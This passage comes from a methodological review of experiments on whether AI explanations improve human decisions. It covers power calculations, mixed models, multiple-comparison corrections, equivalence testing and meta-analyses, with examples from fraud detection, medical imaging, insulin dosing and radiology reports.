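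The paper's summary reports the total effect, 4.4 points. Explanations account for 1.5 of those points, with an uncertainty of roughly three points either way. If the trial had recruited half as many clinicians and found the same averages, the p-values would have been about 0.09 for the score alone and 0.01 for the score with explanations. A careless reader would then have credited the explanations, though they would still have added 1.5 points.

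### How many decisions an experiment needs

A researcher planning an experiment has to choose a significance level and a power. A level of 5% means that an explanation with no effect will produce a significant result one time in twenty. A power of 80% means that a real effect of the chosen size will produce one four times in five. For a baseline accuracy *p* and a difference *d*, the approximate number of independent decisions is:

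Decisions per condition = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. To detect a rise of 3 points from 75%, the researcher needs 15.7 × 0.1875 ÷ 0.0009, or about 3,300 decisions in each condition. To detect a rise of 15 points, about 130 are enough. An effect one-fifth the size takes 25 times as many decisions, because the formula squares the difference. (It also treats chance variation as equal in both conditions. A more exact version gives about 3,100 and 100.)

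Jesus and colleagues planned the explanation stage of their experiment to detect a 15-point difference. If an explanation had truly raised accuracy by 3 points over the score alone, they would have had only about a one in six chance of finding a significant result, even at their lenient 10% level. Three points is a realistic effect to plan for, since Chanda and colleagues measured an effect of 2.8 points in their eye-tracking study of melanoma diagnosis.

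Measuring recovery from AI error requires even more data, because only cases the AI gets wrong count. To detect a rise in recovery from 40% to 50%, a researcher needs about 380 decisions on AI errors in each condition. If the AI is wrong one time in ten, each condition needs about 3,800 decisions.

### Why decisions are not independent

These figures are valid only if every decision is a separate piece of evidence. But a careless participant gives worse answers throughout, so fifty answers from one person provide less evidence about a display than one answer from each of fifty people.

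The size of the problem depends on the *within-person correlation*, the share of the variation in correct and incorrect answers that comes from lasting differences between people. A correlation of 0.02 sounds negligible. At 75% accuracy, it means that people's true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 6 points. If each person makes *m* decisions and sees only one condition, the required number of decisions grows by this factor:

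1 + (*m* − 1) × correlation

With 50 decisions per person, the factor is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98, so the 3,300 decisions become about 6,500. The table gives approximate figures for a 3-point effect.

| Decisions per person | Decisions per condition | People per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,300 | 3,300 |
| 20 | 4,500 | 225 |
| 50 | 6,500 | 130 |
| 200 | 16,300 | 80 |

Increasing the number of decisions per person from 50 to 200 reduces the required sample by only about 50 people, and no number of decisions would reduce it below about 65. The data-only group can be smaller if the researcher expects the score to have a large effect. With 130 people in the score group, 30 in the data-only group would be enough to detect a score effect of about 5 points.

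Showing the same people every condition reduces these numbers, as in the 2024 melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues. Their accuracy test used each of the 116 participants as a unit, but their tests of confidence and trust treated 1,714 pairs of ratings as independent, although each clinician supplied about 15 of them. Makin and Orban de Xivry call this mistake inflating the units of analysis. If changes in confidence from the same clinician had a correlation of 0.2, the correct confidence interval would be almost twice as wide. The rise in confidence was large enough to remain significant, but a smaller one might not have.

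Decisions on the same case are not independent either, because a misleading explanation may fool everyone who reads it. Suppose the explanation effect varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 20 points, and an experiment uses ten questions. As an estimate for other questions, the average effect is then uncertain by about 14 points either way, however many people take part. The 24-point effect that Cohen and colleagues found on ten law-test questions is larger than that margin, but a 10-point effect would not be.

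### A model with two planned contrasts

A *mixed model* handles both kinds of dependence at once. It estimates the effects of the displays while allowing some people to be better than others and some cases to be harder than others. For correct and incorrect answers, a suitable model is:

log-odds of a correct answer = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × Score + *b*₂ × Explanation + person + case

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of an incorrect one. "Person" and "case" are *random effects*, adjustments that the model assumes come from a bell curve around zero. The researcher codes the conditions like this:

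| Condition | Score | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 0 | 0 |
| Data and score | 1 | 0 |
| Data, score and explanation | 1 | 1 |

With this coding, *b*₁ is the score effect and *b*₂ is the explanation effect, each with its own test. Many statistics programs instead compare every condition with the first one by default. The coefficient labeled "explanation" is then the total effect, and a researcher who reads it as the explanation effect makes the error described at the start of this section.

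The coefficients need converting back into percentage points. A *b*₂ of 0.17 is a gain of about 3 points for a typical person and case with a 75% chance of a correct answer, but less than 1 point when that chance is 95%. Decision times can go into an ordinary mixed model, preferably as logarithms so that a few very slow decisions don't dominate.

The statistical model should also let the explanation effect vary from person to person if people work in several conditions, and from case to case if the same cases appear in several conditions. Leaving out this variation amounts to assuming that the explanation helps everyone equally on every case, and it makes the interval too narrow.

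*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) used similar mixed models for accuracy and for reliance on the AI, with the AI's confidence and correctness as additional variables. In their step-by-step puzzle study, Cohen and colleagues used a related method that accounted for repeated answers by the same person but not for repeated use of the same puzzle.

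### What three experts can show

Three participants are too few for a mixed model to estimate how much people in general differ. In the fraud follow-up, Amarasinghe and colleagues instead gave each analyst a separate term in their regressions, which removes differences in the analysts' average speed and accuracy. Since they had assigned payments to conditions at random, they could use hundreds of decisions to test whether a display changed how these three analysts handled payments of this kind.

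That was nearly all the organisation needed to know, because the three were the only analysts it had available for the work. Applying the result to other analysts is harder. Suppose an explanation raised the accuracy of three experts by 2, 4 and 9 points, and each had reviewed so many cases that these figures were practically exact. The average is 5 points, but the 95% interval for experts in general runs from −4 to +14, and having the same three review more cases would not narrow it.

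A study with three experts also can't show whether explanations help novices more than experienced staff, as Amarasinghe and colleagues acknowledge. Even 500 payments per condition is a modest sample. In the follow-up, accuracy was 0.3 points lower with SHAP added than with the score alone, and the interval for that difference was roughly −5 to +4.5 points even if every decision was independent.

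### Choosing the effect to plan for

*Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) found that 111 of 126 quantitative user studies reported no power analysis. Researchers who do one often plan for a generic "medium" effect. For example, *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) used a standard effect size of *f* = 0.25 and calculated that it needed 244 participants for four groups.

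Between two groups, *f* = 0.25 is a difference of half a standard deviation in people's scores. In the example with 75% accuracy and a correlation of 0.02, this is almost 6 percentage points if everyone answers 20 questions and about 4 if they answer 50, because longer tests give less noisy scores. A hospital interested in a 3-point improvement would learn little from the label "medium". The labels also cause confusion, as when *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI* calls a *d* of 0.25 medium, although the conventional medium value is 0.25 for *f* and 0.5 for *d*.

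Basing the effect size on an earlier experiment's results can give a sample size larger than is worth recruiting. *OpenHEXAI* (2024), which describes software for running explanation studies, used its own accuracy results to calculate the sample needed to compare six conditions. It calculated 154 participants for a credit dataset and 22,395 for the RCDV dataset. The second number is so large mainly because the observed differences were small compared with the noise. An effect that takes that many participants to detect may be too small to matter, so the calculation isn't a reason to run an experiment of that size.

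Calculating power from an experiment's own result adds no information beyond the p-value. Amarasinghe and colleagues report a power of almost 70% for the finding that explanations slowed the analysts down, and say this supports confidence in their conclusions. But the p-value was 0.03, which always corresponds to a power of about 70% at a 10% significance level.

The better starting point is the smallest effect that would justify using the explanation, given what it costs in software and staff time.

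### Testing several explanations

An experiment that compares several explanations with the score alone has several chances of a false positive. If no explanation has an effect, three independent tests at the 5% level have a 14% chance (1 − 0.95³) of producing at least one significant result. At the 10% level, the chance is 27%.

Both fraud studies used the 10% significance level. Jesus and colleagues set the chances of a false alarm and a missed effect at 10% each because they considered the two errors equally serious. This is defensible for a company choosing between displays, but readers used to the 5% level can easily miss the difference. The reported p-value for the drop in accuracy when analysts saw the score was 0.08, which is significant at the 10% level but not at the 5% level.

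Jesus and colleagues used the Holm-Bonferroni correction. With three tests, the researcher multiplies the smallest p-value by three, the next by two and the largest by one, and stops at the first result that isn't significant. The paper doesn't give p-values for the difference in accuracy between each explanation condition and the score condition, but they can be calculated from its percentages. In the score condition, 100 of 196 decisions were correct.

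| Explanation | Correct decisions | Gain over the score | p-value | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 178 of 298 | +8.7 points | 0.056 | 0.17 |
| LIME | 174 of 297 | +7.6 points | 0.098 | 0.20 |
| TreeInterpreter | 169 of 299 | +5.5 points | 0.23 | 0.23 |

None of the three gains is significant at the 10% level after the correction, which agrees with the paper's conclusion. Without it, the gains for SHAP and LIME would both have been significant. The three tests also share one comparison group, so three gains in the same direction are weaker evidence than they would be if the tests were independent.

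A researcher who mainly wants to know whether explanations of this type help can pool the explanations and run a single test, which needs no correction for multiple comparisons. Amarasinghe and colleagues did this alongside their separate tests. Pooling the three explanations in the 2021 data gives a gain of 7.3 points and a p-value of 0.063.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

The benefit in the same 2021 decisions is therefore significant at the 10% level if the researcher pools the explanations, but not if the researcher tests them separately and corrects for multiple comparisons. Either analysis is legitimate if chosen beforehand, but trying both and reporting the better result raises the chance of a false positive above the stated 10%.

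*Preregistration* prevents this. Before collecting data, the researcher publishes a dated plan that states the main outcome, the comparisons, the significance level, the sample size and the rules for excluding participants. For a staged experiment, the plan should name the comparison between the explanation condition and the score condition as the test of the explanation.

Jesus and colleagues wrote down their hypotheses before the experiment, but one was too loose to isolate what explanations add. They predicted that explanations would improve performance over the data alone "and/or" over the data and score. Faster decisions than with the data alone were therefore enough to support the hypothesis, even though the score accounted for the gain. They also compared each of three explanations with the score condition on four outcomes, which makes twelve comparisons, and did not specify in their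 plan which outcome mattered most.

The sample size calculation should also account for corrections for multiple tests. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* calculated its sample of 244 participants using a significance level of 0.0125 (0.05 divided by four) because it tested several hypotheses. The paper reports that this calculation did not cover a fifth group, which was added later as a follow-up.

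### No effect found and no useful effect

A non-significant result may only mean that the experiment was too small to detect the explanation's effect, though people often read it as evidence that the explanation doesn't work. To claim that the effect is negligible, a researcher needs an *equivalence test*.

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes the standard procedure for showing that an effect is negligible. Before seeing the data, the researcher sets the smallest effect that would matter in practice. If that is 3 points, the effect counts as negligible when its whole confidence interval lies between −3 and +3. An equivalence test at the 5% level uses the 90% interval rather than the 95% one because it consists of two one-sided tests, one against each limit.

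The result can depend on the limit below which an effect counts as negligible. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) tested whether an explanation mattered more to job seekers when the hiring AI made more errors. As the error rate rose from 10% to 30%, the effect of offering an explanation on people's choices changed by 0.010, with a 90% interval from −0.011 to 0.030. This change counted as negligible under the preregistered limit of 0.05, but not under a stricter limit of 0.03, because the upper end of the interval was 0.0304 before rounding. If the researchers had chosen the limit after seeing the data, they could have reported either result.

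Testing for equivalence also takes a little more data than an ordinary test. With a baseline of 75% and an explanation that has no effect, a researcher needs about 3,600 independent decisions per condition for an 80% chance of showing that the effect is within 3 percentage points of zero.

The 2024 melanoma study came close to providing this kind of evidence. Explanations raised balanced accuracy by 0.9 points (p = 0.34), which implies a 90% interval from about −0.7 to +2.5. For a clinic that would adopt explanations only if they added 3 points or more, this is good evidence that the gain is too small, setting aside the effects of practice and the fixed order of the phases. The interval includes 2 points, so the study doesn't settle the question for a clinic that would accept a gain of that size.

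The results of the trial by Jabbour and colleagues are compatible with a much wider range of effects. In some cases, clinicians saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, which lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The paper concludes that explanations "did not mitigate this harmful effect", but their estimated benefit was 2.3 points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The explanations may have made the harm about a quarter worse or removed more than half of it.

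## Comparing the explanation effect across studies

A single experiment rarely gives a precise estimate of the explanation effect. The trial by Jabbour and colleagues, for example, had wide intervals around its estimates. A *meta-analysis* can estimate the effect more precisely by averaging the results of many experiments.

Some experiments measure accuracy and others measure dose errors or seconds per decision, so researchers first convert each result to a common scale. The usual one is Hedges' *g*, the difference between two conditions divided by the standard deviation of people's scores, with a correction for small samples. If an explanation raises average accuracy from 70% to 73%, and people's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, *g* is about 0.3.

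The researchers then take a weighted average. A random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect varies from one experiment to the next, gives each result this weight:

Weight = 1 ÷ (standard error² + variance of the true effects)

If the true effects vary widely, small experiments count almost as much as large ones. For example, if the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.5, a result with a standard error of 0.1 gets only 1.3 times the weight of one with a standard error of 0.3. If the true effect were the same everywhere, it would get nine times the weight.

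An experiment can contribute to the pooled explanation effect only if it has a score-only condition, because the effect is M(D, S, E) minus M(D, S). The Prescience study has no such condition, so it can contribute only a total effect. The experiment by Marusich and colleagues can contribute an explanation effect even though it had no unaided group. Comparing total effects between experiments with and without explanations doesn't isolate the explanation effect, because the AIs may also differ in accuracy. If one experiment used an accurate AI with explanations and found a total effect of 15 points, and another used a mediocre AI without explanations and found 5, the 10-point difference could come entirely from the AIs' accuracy.

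### What the meta-analyses found

The most recent meta-analysis to compare AI support with and without explanations is *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026). It found that people did better with an explained AI than with no AI, but that explanations added little beyond the AI alone. An initial synthesis in 2022 had found no effect of explanations beyond that of the AI's predictions. In the 2026 analysis, studies with a higher risk of bias, meaning weaknesses that could distort their results, tended to report larger gains, so the true average gain may be even smaller than the pooled estimate.

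A better-known meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), addresses a different question. It pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers and found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Guo and colleagues describe it as covering 370 studies, but 370 is the number of effect sizes, and many experiments supplied several.

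Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone recorded whether the AI gave an explanation in each comparison, and 172 of the 370 effect sizes came from conditions with an explanation. Neither measure differed significantly between conditions with and without explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers "may wish to de-emphasize this line of inquiry".

The analysis only weakly supports that advice. It mixes comparisons within an experiment with comparisons between experiments that differ in many other ways. Its inclusion criteria also don't fit the question. Each experiment had to report the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together, but did not need a score-only condition. These criteria would admit a study designed like the Prescience one but exclude one designed like that of Marusich and colleagues.

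The same team's newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), used AI agents to find and read experiments on generative AI, and pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again outperformed people alone (*g* = 0.53), but unlike in the earlier analysis, the gain was larger when the AI provided an explanation (p = 0.002).

The result is for the total effect, so it doesn't show that the explanations caused the larger gain; the systems that gave explanations may also have given better answers. Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory and did not correct for testing many study features. They also found that smaller experiments reported larger gains over people working alone, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

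### Reviews of medical studies

Some reviews count results instead of averaging them. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies of how explanations affected performance. Five reported an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. A count like this gives a small study the same weight as a large one.

In their 2026 review of medical imaging, Ud Din and colleagues judged only eight of 51 studies to be at low risk of bias. They put 13 at moderate risk and 31 at high risk, but the three counts add up to 52, so one of the figures must be wrong. They rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk, however good its design.

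Of the 34 studies that explicitly measured decisions, 23 reported a positive effect. But the review accepted either no AI or AI without explanations as the baseline, so the 23 include total effects, such as the one from the glioma study.

The low-risk studies give little sign that explanations improve diagnosis. In a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, adding explanatory detail lowered accuracy compared with the simplest AI display. Sümer and colleagues' experiment on genetic syndromes estimated a small loss from explanations, with wide uncertainty. In an emergency department, 45 doctors did not change their diagnoses when an AI gave them predictions and heatmaps for chest X-rays. This suggests that the predictions and heatmaps together had little effect, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations.

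The largest low-risk study randomly assigned 118 people to one of three types of explanation. They preferred counterfactual images to two kinds of heatmap. Counterfactual images show how the picture would have to change for the AI to reverse its prediction. However, the participants were not experts, and the study compared explanations with each other, not with a prediction alone.

### Insulin doses with and without reasons

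In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested all three conditions on a treatment decision. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 patients, first from each patient's records, then with the AI's recommended dose, and finally with the dose and its ten most important reasons. The researchers measured how far each dose was from the dose three specialists recommended.

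| | Data only | Data and AI's dose | Data, dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (units of insulin) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence (1 to 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

Adding the AI's dose and then the explanation reduced error by almost equal amounts, 0.13 and 0.12 units. The total reduction was significant, but neither step was significant on its own. The paper nevertheless concludes that the dose alone "contributed little" while explanations could significantly improve accuracy, because it compares each condition with the data-only condition.

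The researchers also counted how often clinicians adjusted the dose in the same direction as the specialists and came within 20% of their figure. This share rose from 81.9% without the explanation to 84.8% with it. The percentages match 675 and 699 out of 824 doses, which gives p = 0.11 even if every dose was independent. All the clinicians saw the same patients in each condition and went through the conditions in the same order, at least a week apart, so practice may also explain some of the gain.

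The explanation method is related to SHAP but also gives weight to pairs of features. Doctors helped add rules that stop it from contradicting medical knowledge. In one case, a patient's blood sugar had risen after a dose reduction, which the original method counted as a reason for less insulin and the revised method counted as a reason for more. This makes the explanation more sensible, but if the model had used the information wrongly, the revised explanation would hide the mistake from the doctor.

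In ten cases, He and colleagues also shuffled the features and weights in the explanations without telling the clinicians. The benefit of the explanation shrank and sometimes turned into harm, particularly for junior clinicians. This suggests that the content mattered, unlike in the fraud follow-up, where placebos did about as well. But ten cases is a small sample, and the measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so part of the decline may reflect only lower confidence.

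### Lay readers of radiology reports

Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, found a clearer gain. They asked 4,302 online workers to each judge whether one sentence from a radiology report described a normal or an abnormal finding. One group saw only the report, another also saw the AI's answer, and a third saw both, plus the words that had most influenced the answer, such as "normal" and "clear". The researchers compared the majority answer of three people with an expert's.

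With explanations, the odds of a correct majority answer were 1.54 times as high as with the AI's answer alone (p = 0.03). If 85% of majority answers were correct without explanations, about 90% would be correct with them.

This is a direct estimate of the explanation effect from a large sample, but the way participants were assigned weakens it. The paper says that assignment was random, yet it also says that the researchers released the tasks in successive batches, each with a single condition. The groups may therefore have worked at different times and included different kinds of people.

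The paper's claims about when explanations help most are less secure. Its abstract says that explanations work better when the AI is confident, but the estimated effect, in log-odds, was larger when the AI's confidence was low (0.69) than when it was high (0.05). That difference could be due to chance (p is about 0.13). The differences between sentences that people found easy and hard could also be due to chance, because the researchers tested each subgroup separately instead of testing whether the effects differed.

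For sentences that both the AI and most of the unaided group got wrong, 25% of the majority answers were right when people saw only the AI's answer, and 50% were right when they also saw an explanation. Genc and colleagues note that the reasons in such cases often looked irrelevant, for example when the AI treated "left" or "canal" as a sign of disease. A reader without medical training can see that "left" is a poor reason. The comparison probably includes only a few dozen majority answers, so the result is promising but tentative.

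### Why the results differ

Some of the variation may come from the task. Explanations changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +2.8 points in the medical imaging and hospital diagnosis experiments described earlier, but by as much as 24 points on the law-test questions. The studies also differed in their participants, AI systems and explanations, so the task may not be the cause.

The evidence that the task changes the total benefit of AI is stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a study by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy (73%) for several tasks. People scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI on fake hotel reviews, which was still below the AI's own accuracy. They scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI on bird photographs, which was better than either alone. The study did not isolate the effect of an explanation.

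Another plausible reason is that people can check explanations for law-test questions but mostly can't check those for predictions about students. This also rests mainly on comparisons between studies, and there is evidence that it can't be the only reason. Bansal and colleagues also used law-test questions and found no significant gain from explanations. In the experiment by Cohen and colleagues, the expert's explanations added only 7 points on the same questions where ChatGPT-5's added 24. An argument that people could check in principle may still be too short or difficult to help them.

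In the insulin study, accuracy improved significantly among the four junior clinicians but not among the four senior ones. According to He and colleagues, the senior clinicians may have had less to learn because the AI and its explanations were based on expert practice. But a significant improvement in only one group doesn't show that the two groups benefited differently, and four people per group are too few to say much about junior and senior clinicians in general. Across studies, the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which also concerns the total effect, found that online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did. We wouldn't expect that if beginners always benefited most.

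The accuracy formula implies that the AI's accuracy should matter too. Genc, Ahsen and Zhang could have tested this, because they randomly assigned participants to see predictions from either a model that was 89% accurate or one that was 70% accurate. But their analysis only adjusted for which model participants saw and did not test whether explanations helped more with one than with the other.

It is also unclear whether text from a language model works better than a list of features. Cohen and colleagues compared written explanations with heatmaps, but the puzzles and models also differed, so their results can't answer this question. Across studies, the format doesn't seem decisive. On similar income tasks, neither the short rules used by Alufaisan and colleagues nor the GPT-4o texts used by Marusich and colleagues detectably improved accuracy.

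The reviews disagree about whether the type of explanation matters. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* found no significant difference between types. Ud Din and colleagues think that similar cases and medical concepts help clinicians more than heatmaps do. Part of their evidence comes from two studies of prostate scans. In one, ten radiologists rated heatmap-style explanations poorly, and in the other, seven did well with concept-based ones. Both studies were small and their designs differed, so the type of explanation may not be the reason for the different results.

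Explanations may help only if people find out whether their answers were right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis. They compared people using AI with whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. In conditions with explanations, the effect size was *g* = 0.30 when people received feedback and −0.31 when they did not.

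The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0 to 0.94, and only 24 effect sizes came from conditions with both explanations and feedback. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do. Results from individual studies are less encouraging so far. Alufaisan and colleagues and Bansal and colleagues both gave feedback after every answer, and neither found that explanations significantly improved accuracy over showing the AI's prediction alone.
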